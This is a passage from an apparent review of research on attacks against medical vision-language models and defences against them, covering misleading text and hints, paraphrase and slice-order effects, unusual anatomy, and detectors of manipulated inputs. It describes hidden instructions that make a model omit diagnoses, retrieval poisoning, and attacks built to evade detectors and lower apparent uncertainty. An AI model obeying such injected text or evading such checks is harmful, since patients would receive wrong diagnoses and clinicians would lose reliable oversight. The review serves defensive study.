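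The pattern of errors doesn't show whether the injected text changed what the model recognised in the scene or only what it wrote. Accuracy fell most for flow and quantity, while colour stayed fairly accurate. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that injected text overrides moving features more easily than static ones. But a model that reports no bleeding can still describe the scene as red, because the inside of the abdomen usually is, whereas it would contradict itself by describing blood flowing freely. A model that recognised everything correctly and then wrote steps to match a false verdict would therefore make the same errors.

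Paul and colleagues' encoder measurements are better evidence for an effect on perception, because they don't depend on anything the model writes. False text moved the image's vector towards the false diagnosis, and when the tool searched with cropped images, text denying cancer raised the share of non-cancer cases among the five closest matches by 37 percentage points. But a vector can represent both the writing and the lesion, so although the measurements show that the text affects an early stage of processing, they don't show that it erases what the encoder detected. They also come from skin photographs and from encoders other than those in the surgical models.

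The 2026 skin study seems to show the opposite, because accuracy on the diagnosis collapsed while average accuracy on seven other details, such as the lesion's size and its place on the body, fell by only 1.6 points. Güler and colleagues conclude that the attack selectively changes the diagnosis. But the models got these details right less than half the time even without an attack, and some of the details, such as family history, can't be seen in an image. Accuracy on the seven details also doesn't show whether the models still detected the features that make a lesion look malignant.

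Hauke and colleagues instead examined the model's internal activity. They hid an instruction in hospital discharge letters that made Gemma-3-27B write reassuring summaries without diagnoses. A separate model translated Gemma's internal activity into ordinary language, and an automated judge that had not seen the letters checked both the translations and the summaries for signs of manipulation. It found them in 49 of 50 cases using the translations, but in only 2 of 50 using the summaries. With medical images, the figures were 18 of 19 and 4 of 19.

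In the example they show, the translation describes an effort to sound positive and leave things out, which looks more like following the instruction than missing the disease. It doesn't show whether the model still represented the diagnosis it left out, and the translating model may add ideas that weren't in what it translated. The attack was an instruction, while the surgical overlays and the word on the skin images were false claims. The two may well work differently, with an instruction changing what the model tries to write and a false claim changing what it treats as true.

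Which defences could work depends on whether the model still detects the bleeding or the melanoma when the image contains writing. If it does, better training might get it to report them. If the writing has displaced that information in the encoder, the hospital has to remove the writing before the model receives the image.

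## Stress tests with misleading questions, ordinary variation and missing evidence

A doctor's typing error or a patient's unusual kidney can produce the same wrong answer as an attack. Researchers test for such failures by asking about absent findings, rewording questions, reordering images or removing the image. These conditions arise in ordinary work, so the results matter even to hospitals that don't expect attacks. The tests also help measure visual grounding, which accuracy alone does not reveal.

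### Asking about something that isn't there

A model that correctly answers "yes" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" may have found one, or it may answer "yes" to nearly everything. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by pairing each question whose answer is "yes" with one about something absent from the same image. Its test set, ProbMed, has 57,132 questions on 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. For most images, GPT-4 extracted the findings and their positions from published captions. Software then generated a question about each item and another about a randomly chosen incorrect alternative, such as a different organ or disease. Two medically trained reviewers checked a sample of the question-answer pairs and judged 97.79% of them accurate.

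A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. The table shows six of the twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier. The last column is the square of the first score, which is what a model would get if its errors on the two questions were independent.

| Model | Single questions right | Both questions right | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.31% | 55.60% | 58% |
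| Gemini Pro | 75.08% | 55.08% | 56% |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 68.41% | 40.19% | 47% |
| RadFM | 67.70% | 41.00% | 46% |
| LLaVA 1 | 55.82% | 19.30% | 31% |
| LLaVA-Med 1 | 52.26% | 17.90% | 27% |

Stricter scoring lowers the score of any imperfect model, so the average drop of 27.78 points is weaker evidence of vulnerability than Yan and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o's drop is about what the scoring rule alone would produce. The two weakest models are more worrying because they did worse than random guessing, which would get a quarter of the pairs right. This suggests that they often gave both questions in a pair the same answer. A model that always answered "yes" would score 50% on single questions and zero on pairs.

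The title's claim that models do worse than random guessing applies only to specialised questions about diseases and their positions. According to the abstract, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro did worse than guessing on these questions, but according to the introduction, their performance was close to guessing.

### Taking the image away

If a model can answer questions without the image, a high score is poor evidence that it can interpret images. *NeuroQA* (2026) cites a finding by Asadi and colleagues that leading models kept 70% to 99% of their medical VQA accuracy when the images were removed. That ratio exaggerates the problem because guessing preserves part of any score. A model that scores 50% on questions with four options would still score about 25% by guessing, which is half of its original accuracy.

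*MedQA-MM* (2026) reports scores for 13 configurations of open models on six multiple-choice datasets. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the full input, 53.96% with text only and 29.71% with only the answer options. The way the options were written gave some clues to the correct answer. Removing differences in option length lowered accuracy by 6.58 points, and removing words about position lowered it by 4.77.

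The researchers also built a set of 1,000 questions with fewer such clues, on which text-only accuracy was 5.21%. This is far below what guessing would score on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so they may have selected questions that the models got wrong without images. If so, the low score doesn't prove that the clues are gone.

Text can also help for good reasons, because a patient's age, symptoms and history make some diagnoses more likely, and a doctor would use them too. A high score without images therefore mainly points to a weakness in the test. It doesn't show that the model ignores an image when it has one.

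A high benchmark score doesn't show how much a model relies on images. *PathoJev* (2026) reports results for two versions of PathoJev, a pathology model from October 2026. On PathVQA, the smaller version scored 94.6% with images and 62.1% without them, while the larger version scored 95.1% and 86.2%. The larger version could answer most questions from the text, so its higher score with images is not evidence that it reads slides better. On OmniMedVQA, removing the images lowered the smaller version's score from 75.3% to 39.8%, so the images mattered a good deal there.

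Small general models also lose accuracy without images. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), SmolVLM2-2.2B and Phi-3.5-vision both scored about 40% with images. Without them, SmolVLM2 lost 19.6 percentage points and Phi-3.5-vision lost 6.9. SmolVLM2 fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because it defaulted to one answer position. Its larger drop may therefore be partly due to this default rather than to better use of images.

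The same problem affects yes/no questions. Suppose two models read 100 X-rays correctly, 80 of which show no pneumothorax. When the images are removed, one model answers "no" every time and still scores 80%, while the other refuses to answer and scores zero, even though both use the X-rays equally well.

*JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese licensing examinations, sorts questions by whether the model was right only with the image, only without it, both times or neither time. This shows where adding the image turned a right answer into a wrong one, which an overall drop in accuracy does not show.

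*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested models with blank images on 60 Italian examination questions chosen because they required the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by more than 25% for GPT-4o but by less than 10% for three other models. With only 60 questions, a few answers could account for much of a small drop.

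The chest radiography study audits eight open systems with a stronger design. It swaps X-rays, taking their labels into account, and covers parts of the image. Radiologists read the same altered images, which helps establish whether the changes removed the evidence. The baselines are two language models that receive only the question, and a simple classifier that receives only the image. The study concludes that benchmark accuracy doesn't establish that a model uses the radiograph.

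### Rewording the question

Lau and colleagues' 2018 model often gave different answers to two versions of the same question, and newer models still do. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used GPT-4 to write about 92,000 rewordings of 19,748 questions about chest X-rays from Boston and Valencia, then tested six open medical models.

On the Boston X-rays, flip rates ranged from 8.1% for MedGemma-27B to 55.1% for RadFM, a model from 2023. On the Valencia X-rays, MedGemma-27B's rate was 9.9%, but the smaller MedGemma-4B's was 42.4%, up from 15.6% on the Boston X-rays. A low rate at one hospital may therefore not hold at another.

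These figures count a question as flipped if any of its three to five rewordings changed the answer, so they don't give the chance that a single rewording does. If each of five rewordings had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the flip rate would be 23%.

Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", seldom flipped the answer (6% to 8%). Changing "Is there X?" to a phrasing such as "Is there any sign of X?" flipped it far more often (25% to 35%). Some of these changes may be reasonable, because "any sign of" arguably asks for weaker evidence, though Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the questions as equivalent. They also found a pattern of activity inside MedGemma-4B that was strong for formal phrasing and weak for casual phrasing, and the model answered formal questions more cautiously. Holding this activity at a fixed level reduced the flip rate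 by 31% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

A model can give stable answers because it ignores the image. To test this, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced X-rays with plain grey images. MedGemma-27B still gave the same answer 85.0% of the time, and MedGemma-4B did so 66.4% of the time. When they substituted another patient's X-ray, the larger model changed its answer in 19.6% of cases and the smaller one in 30.8%. The researchers suggest that the larger model's consistency comes partly from relying on text.

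That may be true, but a model that read every X-ray perfectly could produce similar numbers. If 10% of X-rays show a finding, swapping one patient's X-ray for another's at random changes the right answer only 18% of the time. A perfect model that answered "no" to a grey image would still give its original answer 90% of the time. Researchers need to swap in X-rays known to have a different right answer and check whether the model's answer changes.

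The same objection applies to the proposal in *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) to classify each answer by whether it stays the same when the question is reworded and whether it changes when the image is removed. A correct "no" that remains "no" without the image would look as if it came from the text alone, even if the model had interpreted the X-ray properly.

Medghalchi, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) studied typing errors and clinical shorthand in *When Minor Edits Matter*. They had a language model make small, clinically plausible edits to multiple-choice questions about ultrasound images. They report realistic gaps in the robustness of current medical models, and they examine how attack success relates to the models' confidence and to the strength of the model that writes the edits. Because the edits are designed to cause errors, the results reflect the effect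 of unfavourable wording rather than the average effect of a busy doctor's typing.

### Reordering scans and removing the tumour

A brain MRI usually contains many slices, and their order in the input should not affect the diagnosis. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) used scans from 90 patients whose diagnoses had been confirmed by tissue examination. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a cancer that had spread there.

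Four models had to choose between the two diagnoses or answer "unsure". The proprietary models were Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026). The researchers reversed the slices, reversed the order in which the prompt named the diagnoses, or reworded the prompt. In a separate test, they removed every slice on which two neuroradiologists had marked tumour or swelling.

The table gives accuracy on the original input, flip rates after each change, and the share of patients who still received a diagnosis after the tumour slices were removed. T1 scans with contrast highlight active tumour, and T2 scans highlight fluid and swelling.

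| Model and scan | Accuracy | Slices reversed | Diagnoses reversed in prompt | Prompt reworded | Diagnosis without tumour slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T1 | 80.0% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 63.3% | 21.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4, T1 | 72.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 52.2% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T1 | 60.0% | 7.8% | 14.4% | 8.9% | 31.1% |
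| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 45.6% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B, T1 | 63.6% | 23.9% | 59.1% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

MedGemma-27B's result is the most serious. Naming metastasis before glioblastoma changed its answer for most patients, so the order of the options often mattered more than the scan. The same model had the lowest flip rates when Sadanandan and Behzadan reworded questions about chest X-rays, which suggests that stability on one task is a weak predictor of stability on another.

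The smaller rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are harder to interpret because reordering may not have caused every flip. Khoramfar and colleagues used settings that reduce random variation, but commercial models can still vary, and the paper doesn't include how often the models changed their answers when given exactly the same input twice. Models in the skin study by Güler and colleagues sometimes changed their answers to identical inputs.

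A changed answer can also be an improvement. Reversing the T2 slices changed GPT-5.4's answer for 13 patients, and ten of those changes corrected an error. Before the reversal, the model was right about only half of the patients, on a distinction that radiologists also find difficult, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses.

When the order of the T2 slices was reversed, GPT-5.4 switched its answer about which side of the brain the tumour was on in 20.5% of cases, even though reversing the order doesn't mirror any slice. The difficulty of the diagnosis can't explain these errors. They suggest that the model confuses a slice's place in the sequence with what the slice shows.

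After the researchers removed the tumour slices, the right response was "unsure". The models became more cautious. GPT-5.4's share of "unsure" answers on T1 scans rose from 3.3% to 73.3%, so the images clearly affected whether it answered. Gemini still gave a diagnosis in 58.9% of T1 cases and MedGemma in 76.1%. The prompt may have encouraged this by presenting the case as one of two tumours. The models could report that no slice showed a tumour, but their only options for the diagnosis were the two tumours and "unsure". A doctor could ask a question that makes the same assumption, and an incomplete upload could leave out the relevant slices.

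### Hints from the user

Doctors often include an opinion in a question, and that opinion may be wrong. In *Med-R²*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on CT and MRI questions with helpful, neutral or misleading hints. The test set contains 42,432 images and 110,406 questions. The table shows how accurately three sizes of Hulu-Med, an open medical model, detected abnormalities and identified lesions.

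| Model and task | Helpful hint | Neutral hint | Misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-4B, detection | 77.3% | 73.6% | 43.5% |
| Hulu-Med-7B, detection | 84.0% | 78.9% | 33.3% |
| Hulu-Med-14B, detection | 96.1% | 92.9% | 65.7% |
| Hulu-Med-4B, identification | 86.4% | 54.9% | 20.7% |
| Hulu-Med-7B, identification | 75.3% | 64.5% | 35.1% |
| Hulu-Med-14B, identification | 87.8% | 60.2% | 27.9% |

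Misleading hints lowered accuracy by 27 to 46 points compared with neutral ones. Helpful hints added only 3 to 5 points on detection but 11 to 32 on identification, where the models were less accurate on their own. The largest model was least affected by misleading hints on detection but not on identification. These results are consistent with hints having the most influence when the visual evidence seems weak.

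Even the neutral questions contained vague or uncertain cues, so the results don't show how the models would answer a plain question. The overall scores also average across all the types of hint, so a model that copied every hint could get a middling score by being right only when the hint was right.

Misleading questions still lowered accuracy when the relevant places in the image were marked. In another task, where models had to choose which coloured box contained a lesion, Hulu-Med-14B scored 68.9% with a helpful question and 48.9% with a misleading one.

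*Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs* (2026) reports that medical models tend to follow what users tell them, whether or not it is accurate. In this study, training the model to examine the image and the user's claim separately, then compare them before answering, considerably improved its resistance to wrong claims. Ma and colleagues also improved Hulu-Med's results on misleading questions by fine-tuning it on their own data.

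But always resisting the user would be a mistake. If a doctor's remarks are right 90% of the time and the model alone is right 70% of the time, the model will be more accurate if it follows the doctor. *Aloe-Vision* found such a loss of accuracy on questions with a suggested label after training its larger model against misleading cues. But a second opinion has to be independent to be useful, because a model that repeats the doctor's view adds nothing when that view is right and reinforces the error when it is wrong.

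A model may also follow reasoning that looks like its own. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) has an editor change one important detail in a model's written reasoning about a medical image, such as left to right or present to absent, and leave the rest alone. The edited text then supports a different answer. Because the image stays the same, a model that changes its answer has followed the text. The study attributes this to where the reasoning appears, not to who produced it. A false finding from an earlier step could therefore spread to the final answer without any hint from the user.

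### Bodies that differ from the textbook

What models have learned about normal bodies can also mislead them. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) matched 100 images of unusual anatomy with 100 typical ones and asked simple questions, such as how many fingers or kidneys an image shows. The 25 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy.

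The table shows some of the models alongside three medical students. The last column gives the share of unusual images for which the answer given would have been right for a typical body.

| Reader | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Textbook answer on unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
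| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on typical anatomy but below average on unusual anatomy, so a test with only typical patients would have made it look like the best choice. When an image showed a single fused kidney, the models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. Ordinary test sets are unlikely to reveal this problem. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined, so a model that got every such case wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points in a representative sample.

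Neither larger models nor more reasoning helped much with unusual anatomy. The smallest Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, scored 25.0%, and the largest, with 235 billion, scored 25.9%. Warning models that the anatomy might be unusual improved accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of the eight models tested, but the gap remained. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, models chose it for only 2.5% of the unusual images.

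Mayer and colleagues also ran the reverse test, giving models a false description of what was normal, and the models then failed on typical images. These results show that text can override clear visual evidence in either direction, but they do not show where in the model the failure begins. The encoder may represent the sixth finger too weakly, so that the answer follows the expectation, or the language model may fail to use a good representation from the encoder. The skin-image comparison in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* supports the second explanation, since the encoder alone did better than the complete model. Mayer and colleagues think both probably contribute.

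The gap reversed on a small set of questions about treatment decisions. Three models did better on unusual anatomy than on typical anatomy, apparently because they tended to choose the more cautious option whatever the image showed. That option was correct for the unusual cases, so testing only those cases would have made the models seem better at interpreting the images than they were.

### Is this the weakness that computed attacks exploit?

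If an answer doesn't depend on the image at all, changing the pixels can't alter it. Weak grounding in the image therefore can't fully explain why models are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and it can even protect against them.

A simple example shows how the two problems can pull in opposite directions. Suppose a model adds a score from the image to a score from the text to decide whether there is a pneumothorax. A visible pneumothorax contributes 2g, where g is the weight the model gives the image, and the text contributes −1 because most X-rays don't show one. A pixel attack changes the image's contribution to −g, while a misleading remark changes the text's contribution to −3. Converting the total score to a probability as before gives these chances of a "yes":

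| Weight given to the image | No manipulation | Pixel attack | Misleading remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% | 22% | 8% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 27% |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 73% |

The model with the lowest weight misses the pneumothorax even without manipulation, so an attack can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model with the highest weight still answers correctly despite the misleading remark, but after the pixel attack it gives the wrong answer with the highest confidence of all the models. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows why a model's resistance to misleading questions doesn't predict its resistance to altered pixels.

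The white-box results fit this account. Under Loughzali and colleagues' attack, LLaVA-Med correctly answered 1% of the easy questions it had previously got right, so those earlier answers could not have come from the text alone. Pramana and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 26.07% under attack, whereas the smaller PathoJev scored 39.8% on OmniMedVQA with no image. The models and the selection of questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an attacked image may be worse than no image because it can point to a wrong answer.

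The faults can still combine. The model that Loughzali and colleagues attacked seemed to fall back on habitual answers, and models shown unusual anatomy similarly often gave the textbook answer. When an attack, a missing slice or a weak encoder removes the visual evidence, patterns learned from text may determine which wrong answer the patient receives.

Weak grounding can also mean using the wrong part of the image. A model might recognise pneumonia from a faint texture in the background instead of from the lungs. Its accuracy would fall when the image was removed, so it would appear well grounded, but small pixel changes could easily erase the cue. Covering the lungs would expose this fault, because the model would still give the same answer.

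Training methods may therefore fix one problem but not the other. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes CORAL, which uses pairs of similar images with different labels and penalises a model for answers that don't depend on the image. In the simple example, this would increase the weight on the image, which helps against misleading remarks but not against pixel attacks. Adversarial training could have the opposite effect if a model learned to withstand altered images by relying on the question. SafeMed-R1's 84.45% under attack would be much less impressive if the same model scored 80% without images, and Pramana and colleagues don't report its score without them.

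## Tests of software that tries to detect manipulated inputs and wrong answers

A hospital that can't make its model withstand every attack could add software that raises an alarm. It might check whether anyone has altered the file, whether the input looks like an attack, or whether the image supports the answer. A case that passes one of these checks can still fail the others.

Models can give baseless answers even when nobody has altered the image. In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays but supplied genuine images of something else, such as a retina, cells or another organ. A doctor could create the same mismatch by uploading the wrong image by mistake. The models could reply that the question didn't suit the image, but those with medical training, all from 2025 or earlier, often gave confident wrong answers. The general model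 GPT-4V did very well, probably because telling a retina from a chest takes little medical knowledge.

A tampered input can also look normal. If an attacker replaces a patient's X-ray with a healthy person's, a search for suspicious pixels finds nothing because the new image is an ordinary X-ray. If an attacker instead adds a fake pneumothorax to a healthy patient's X-ray and the model reports it, the answer is wrong but matches the image.

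### Signatures and watermarks

A digital signature makes it possible to detect changes to a file. A computer at the scanner runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and uses a secret key to compute a signature from that string. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. Changing one pixel by one step produces a different hash, so the check fails. Signatures can therefore expose an adversarial perturbation of any size, or faint writing in a margin, even if the type of attack is new.

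A valid signature shows only that the signer had the key and that the file hasn't changed since signing. If malicious software alters an X-ray before it reaches the signing computer, the hospital signs the altered version and every later signature check passes. The same happens when a pathologist writes a wrong tumour stage on a glass slide before scanning it. If someone swaps in a healthy person's X-ray, that file has its own valid signature, so the check detects the swap only if the signature covers the patient's identity and software compares that identity with the record. The signature doesn't cover the question the doctor types.

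Harmless changes also invalidate signatures. MedGemma's resizing step changes nearly every pixel value, so the hospital has to check the file's signature before that step. A photograph a patient uploads to a public chatbot will usually have no signature, and a missing signature is not evidence of tampering.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in an image's pixels. Fragile watermarks break when someone edits the image. In a simple version, software sets the last binary digit of every pixel value to match a secret pattern, changing each value by at most one step. Later edits disturb the pattern, which can show where the image was changed. But raising a value by four steps leaves its last binary digit unchanged, so this version would miss some attacks. Better designs make the pattern depend on the rest of the image. Robust watermarks survive compression and resizing, which helps to trace where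 an image came from, but they may also survive an adversarial perturbation. Neither kind can reveal changes made before the watermark was added.

### Detectors of attacked images

When a file has no signature, or may have been tampered with before signing, software can look for traces of an attack in the image. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested this on classifiers for diabetic eye disease, pneumothorax and melanoma. All three chose between two labels and did not answer questions. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, PGD cut the pneumothorax classifier's accuracy from 94% to zero.

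The researchers then trained detectors to separate attacked images from clean ones, using the classifier's internal values for each image. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC for this task across four attacks. Random guessing would again score 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many clean images have similar values | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
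| Distances to the most similar images | 0.94–1.00 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.65–0.96 |
| The internal values themselves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| The internal values, rounded | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |

On everyday photographs, such detectors often scored below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that medical images produce simpler patterns inside a classifier, so the distortions from an attack stand out more. They also found that detectors trained on one attack recognised the other three perfectly. But that experiment used the same underlying images for training and testing, so it is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on new patients.

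These scores apply to attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, designed attacks on similar classifiers to evade the detectors too, and detection scores fell sharply, in some cases to almost zero. A score near zero is worse than guessing, because the detector rates attacked images as more normal than clean ones. A hospital could retrain its detector on the new attacks, but the attacker could then adapt again.

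It is unclear how far the results for classifiers apply to vision-language models. In Loughzali and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-Med, the harmful attack moved the encoder's vectors a long way. Even a large shift may be hard to detect, because a detector receives only the altered image and cannot compare its vectors with those of the original. If an attack moves a chest X-ray's vectors into the region of ordinary abdominal images, they may look normal to the detector.

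In a 2026 test, Yang and colleagues tried to protect a reference collection from their poisoning attack by removing images and texts that were unusual or suspiciously alike, as well as image-text pairs that didn't match. The attack's success rate hardly changed. The images in the false entries resembled natural ones, and the texts were clinically plausible and consistent with the images. Filters applied during the search didn't stop the attack either.

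The supervising model that Clusmann and colleagues added gave little protection against hidden instructions. Hauke and colleagues' translations of Gemma's internal activity worked far better, but a hospital that uses a commercial chatbot has no access to the chatbot's internal activity.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Software can also check the answer, whatever caused it to be wrong. A model that is guessing may answer differently each time, so disagreement among repeated answers could serve as an alarm. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested this on 706 image questions with GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). Each model answered every question 15 times, at a setting that makes answers vary, and then grouped its own answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers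 in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 when all 15 answers agree and 1.18 when all differ. The stricter of two filters rejected every question with an H above 0.3.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions kept | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on kept questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Share of wrong answers rejected | 77% | 50% |
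| Share of right answers rejected | 30% | 12% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published results. GPT-4.1's 68.3% is also calculated, because the 63.8% given in the abstract doesn't match the results for the two datasets or the reported gain of 13.5 points.

The filter mostly rejected the questions a doctor would most want answered. About four fifths of the rejected questions asked for an abnormality or a diagnosis, while questions about the type of scan usually passed. GPT-4.1's answers passed the filter on 31 of 125 abnormality questions, and 28 of those 31 answers were wrong. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass by repeating the same error.

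The cutoff is also a poor fit for yes/no questions. With only two possible meanings, the entropy can't exceed 0.301. Nine "yes" answers and six "no" answers score 0.29 and pass, so the strict filter would reject only an 8–7 split. The looser filter, with a cutoff of 0.6, would reject nothing.

Tests on medical models gave weaker results. Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, compared several alarms on four models, including two versions of MedGemma, and three medical VQA datasets. The entropy of repeated answers had an average AUC of only 0.574 for detecting wrong answers. Their own measure, CEBaG, needs just one answer and averaged 0.679. It is calculated as

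σ × (1 + |G|/L)

where L is the number of tokens in the answer and σ is the spread of their log-probabilities. G is the change in the log-probability of the whole answer when the model receives the image as well as the question. Using σ alone gave 0.670, so comparing the model with and without the image added almost nothing.

### CLEAR

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents CLEAR, a method for radiology reports and medical VQA that tests whether part of an answer depends on the relevant part of the image. Suppose a model writes that an X-ray shows a small pneumothorax and a normal heart. CLEAR splits this into two phrases. For each phrase, another model marks the matching region of the image, CLEAR blurs it, and the original model answers the same question again. If the model reported the pneumothorax because of what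 that region showed, the phrase should change or disappear. If the phrase stays, the region may have had little influence on it.

CLEAR also measures how well each phrase matches the image before and after blurring. A small statistical model combines these signs into a risk between 0 and 1. The method doesn't need the original model's parameters. *VIHD* (2026) describes a related detector that hides parts of the visual input and compares repeated answers with and without those parts.

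For medical VQA, Zou and colleagues used 200 open questions from VQA-RAD and 5,610 from MIMIC-Diff-VQA, a chest X-ray dataset, excluding yes/no questions. Two language models compared the answers with reference answers to label each phrase as supported or unsupported, and the researchers kept only the labels both models agreed on. This may have removed many of the hard cases. The table gives AUC for CLEAR and two alternatives. "Entropy" uses only repeated answers, while "visual entropy" also uses repeated answers about altered versions of the image.

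| Model | Entropy, VQA-RAD | Visual entropy, VQA-RAD | CLEAR, VQA-RAD | Entropy, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | Visual entropy, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | CLEAR, MIMIC-Diff-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.706 | 0.746 | 0.775 | 0.660 | 0.673 | 0.695 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.740 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.637 | 0.676 | 0.739 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.689 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.725 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.642 | 0.648 | 0.684 |

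On VQA-RAD, CLEAR was no better than visual entropy on average, but on MIMIC-Diff-VQA it was better by about 0.04. Even at its best, CLEAR would rank a supported phrase as riskier than an unsupported one more than a fifth of the time.

Scores for the same method also vary between studies. For MedGemma-4B on the open questions in VQA-RAD, the entropy of repeated answers scores 0.706 here but 0.619 in the tests by Asadi and colleagues. This difference is larger than most of CLEAR's gains. Asadi and colleagues judged whole answers and counted any that did not perfectly match the reference as wrong. *UniVRSE* (2025) presents a version of visual entropy and states that its score measures the model's uncertainty, not whether a particular answer is correct.

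The main result in the CLEAR paper is a rise in AUPRC from 85.10% to 90.23% on chest X-ray reports. AUPRC summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all alarm thresholds, so even random alarms score well when most phrases are unsupported. On the same set of reports, a simple method that did worse than guessing on Lingshu's output (AUC 0.41) still had an AUPRC of 71.5%.

A smaller test used 200 phrases in matched pairs. One phrase in each pair was correct, and the other differed in a single detail, such as "left" instead of "right" or "present" instead of "absent". CLEAR's AUC was 0.821 on the questions and 0.801 on the reports.

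Statements that something is normal or absent appeared in 80% of CLEAR's false alarms and 87% of the unsupported phrases it missed. Such statements are common, so these percentages don't prove that they are harder to check. They probably are, though, because if a model says "no pneumothorax", blurring the lung will often leave that phrase unchanged whether it is true or false. An attacker who wants to hide a disease has to make the model say that the disease is absent or that the image is normal.

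### Why an attacked answer can look reliable

Zou and colleagues tested CLEAR on ordinary errors, not on attacked images. It might catch some attacks and miss others, because a wrong answer caused by an attack depends on the pixels the attacker altered. If the blurred region contains those pixels, the false finding may disappear as a real one would, and CLEAR would miss the attack. If the altered pixels lie elsewhere, the false finding may persist and trigger an alarm.

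Repeating the question has a different weakness, because the model still works from the same altered image each time. In the earlier weighted-sum example, the model gave "yes" a 73% probability before the attack. With a budget of 8/255, twice the one used there, this probability falls to 2.4%. Fifteen repeated answers would then all be "no" about 70% of the time, giving an entropy of zero, so the model would look more certain of the wrong answer than it had been of the right one.

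This happens because many attacks keep raising the loss after the answer has changed. If an attack stopped as soon as "no" became the more likely answer, the model's probability for "no" would be close to 50%, and repeated answers would often disagree.

Experiments on general images show the same effect. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that attacks on CLIP often lowered its measured uncertainty as well as its accuracy. Hidden text can also lower apparent uncertainty. The models that Güler and colleagues tested on skin images changed their diagnoses less often when a false word was present. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, showed on general models that an attacker with full access can directly manipulate confidence scores to favour wrong answers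 over right ones without changing any answer.

### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Even a good detector of attacks would mostly raise false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose a hospital processes 100,000 images, of which 10 are manipulated. A detector catches 95% of the manipulated images and passes 99% of the clean ones. It raises 9.5 true alarms on average, and about 1,000 false ones, which is 1% of 99,990. The share of alarms that are right is

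9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) = 0.94%

If each alarm took five minutes to investigate, staff would spend 84 hours finding nine or ten attacks. The table shows how the result changes with the number of attacks and the share of clean images that pass, assuming the detector catches 95% of attacks.

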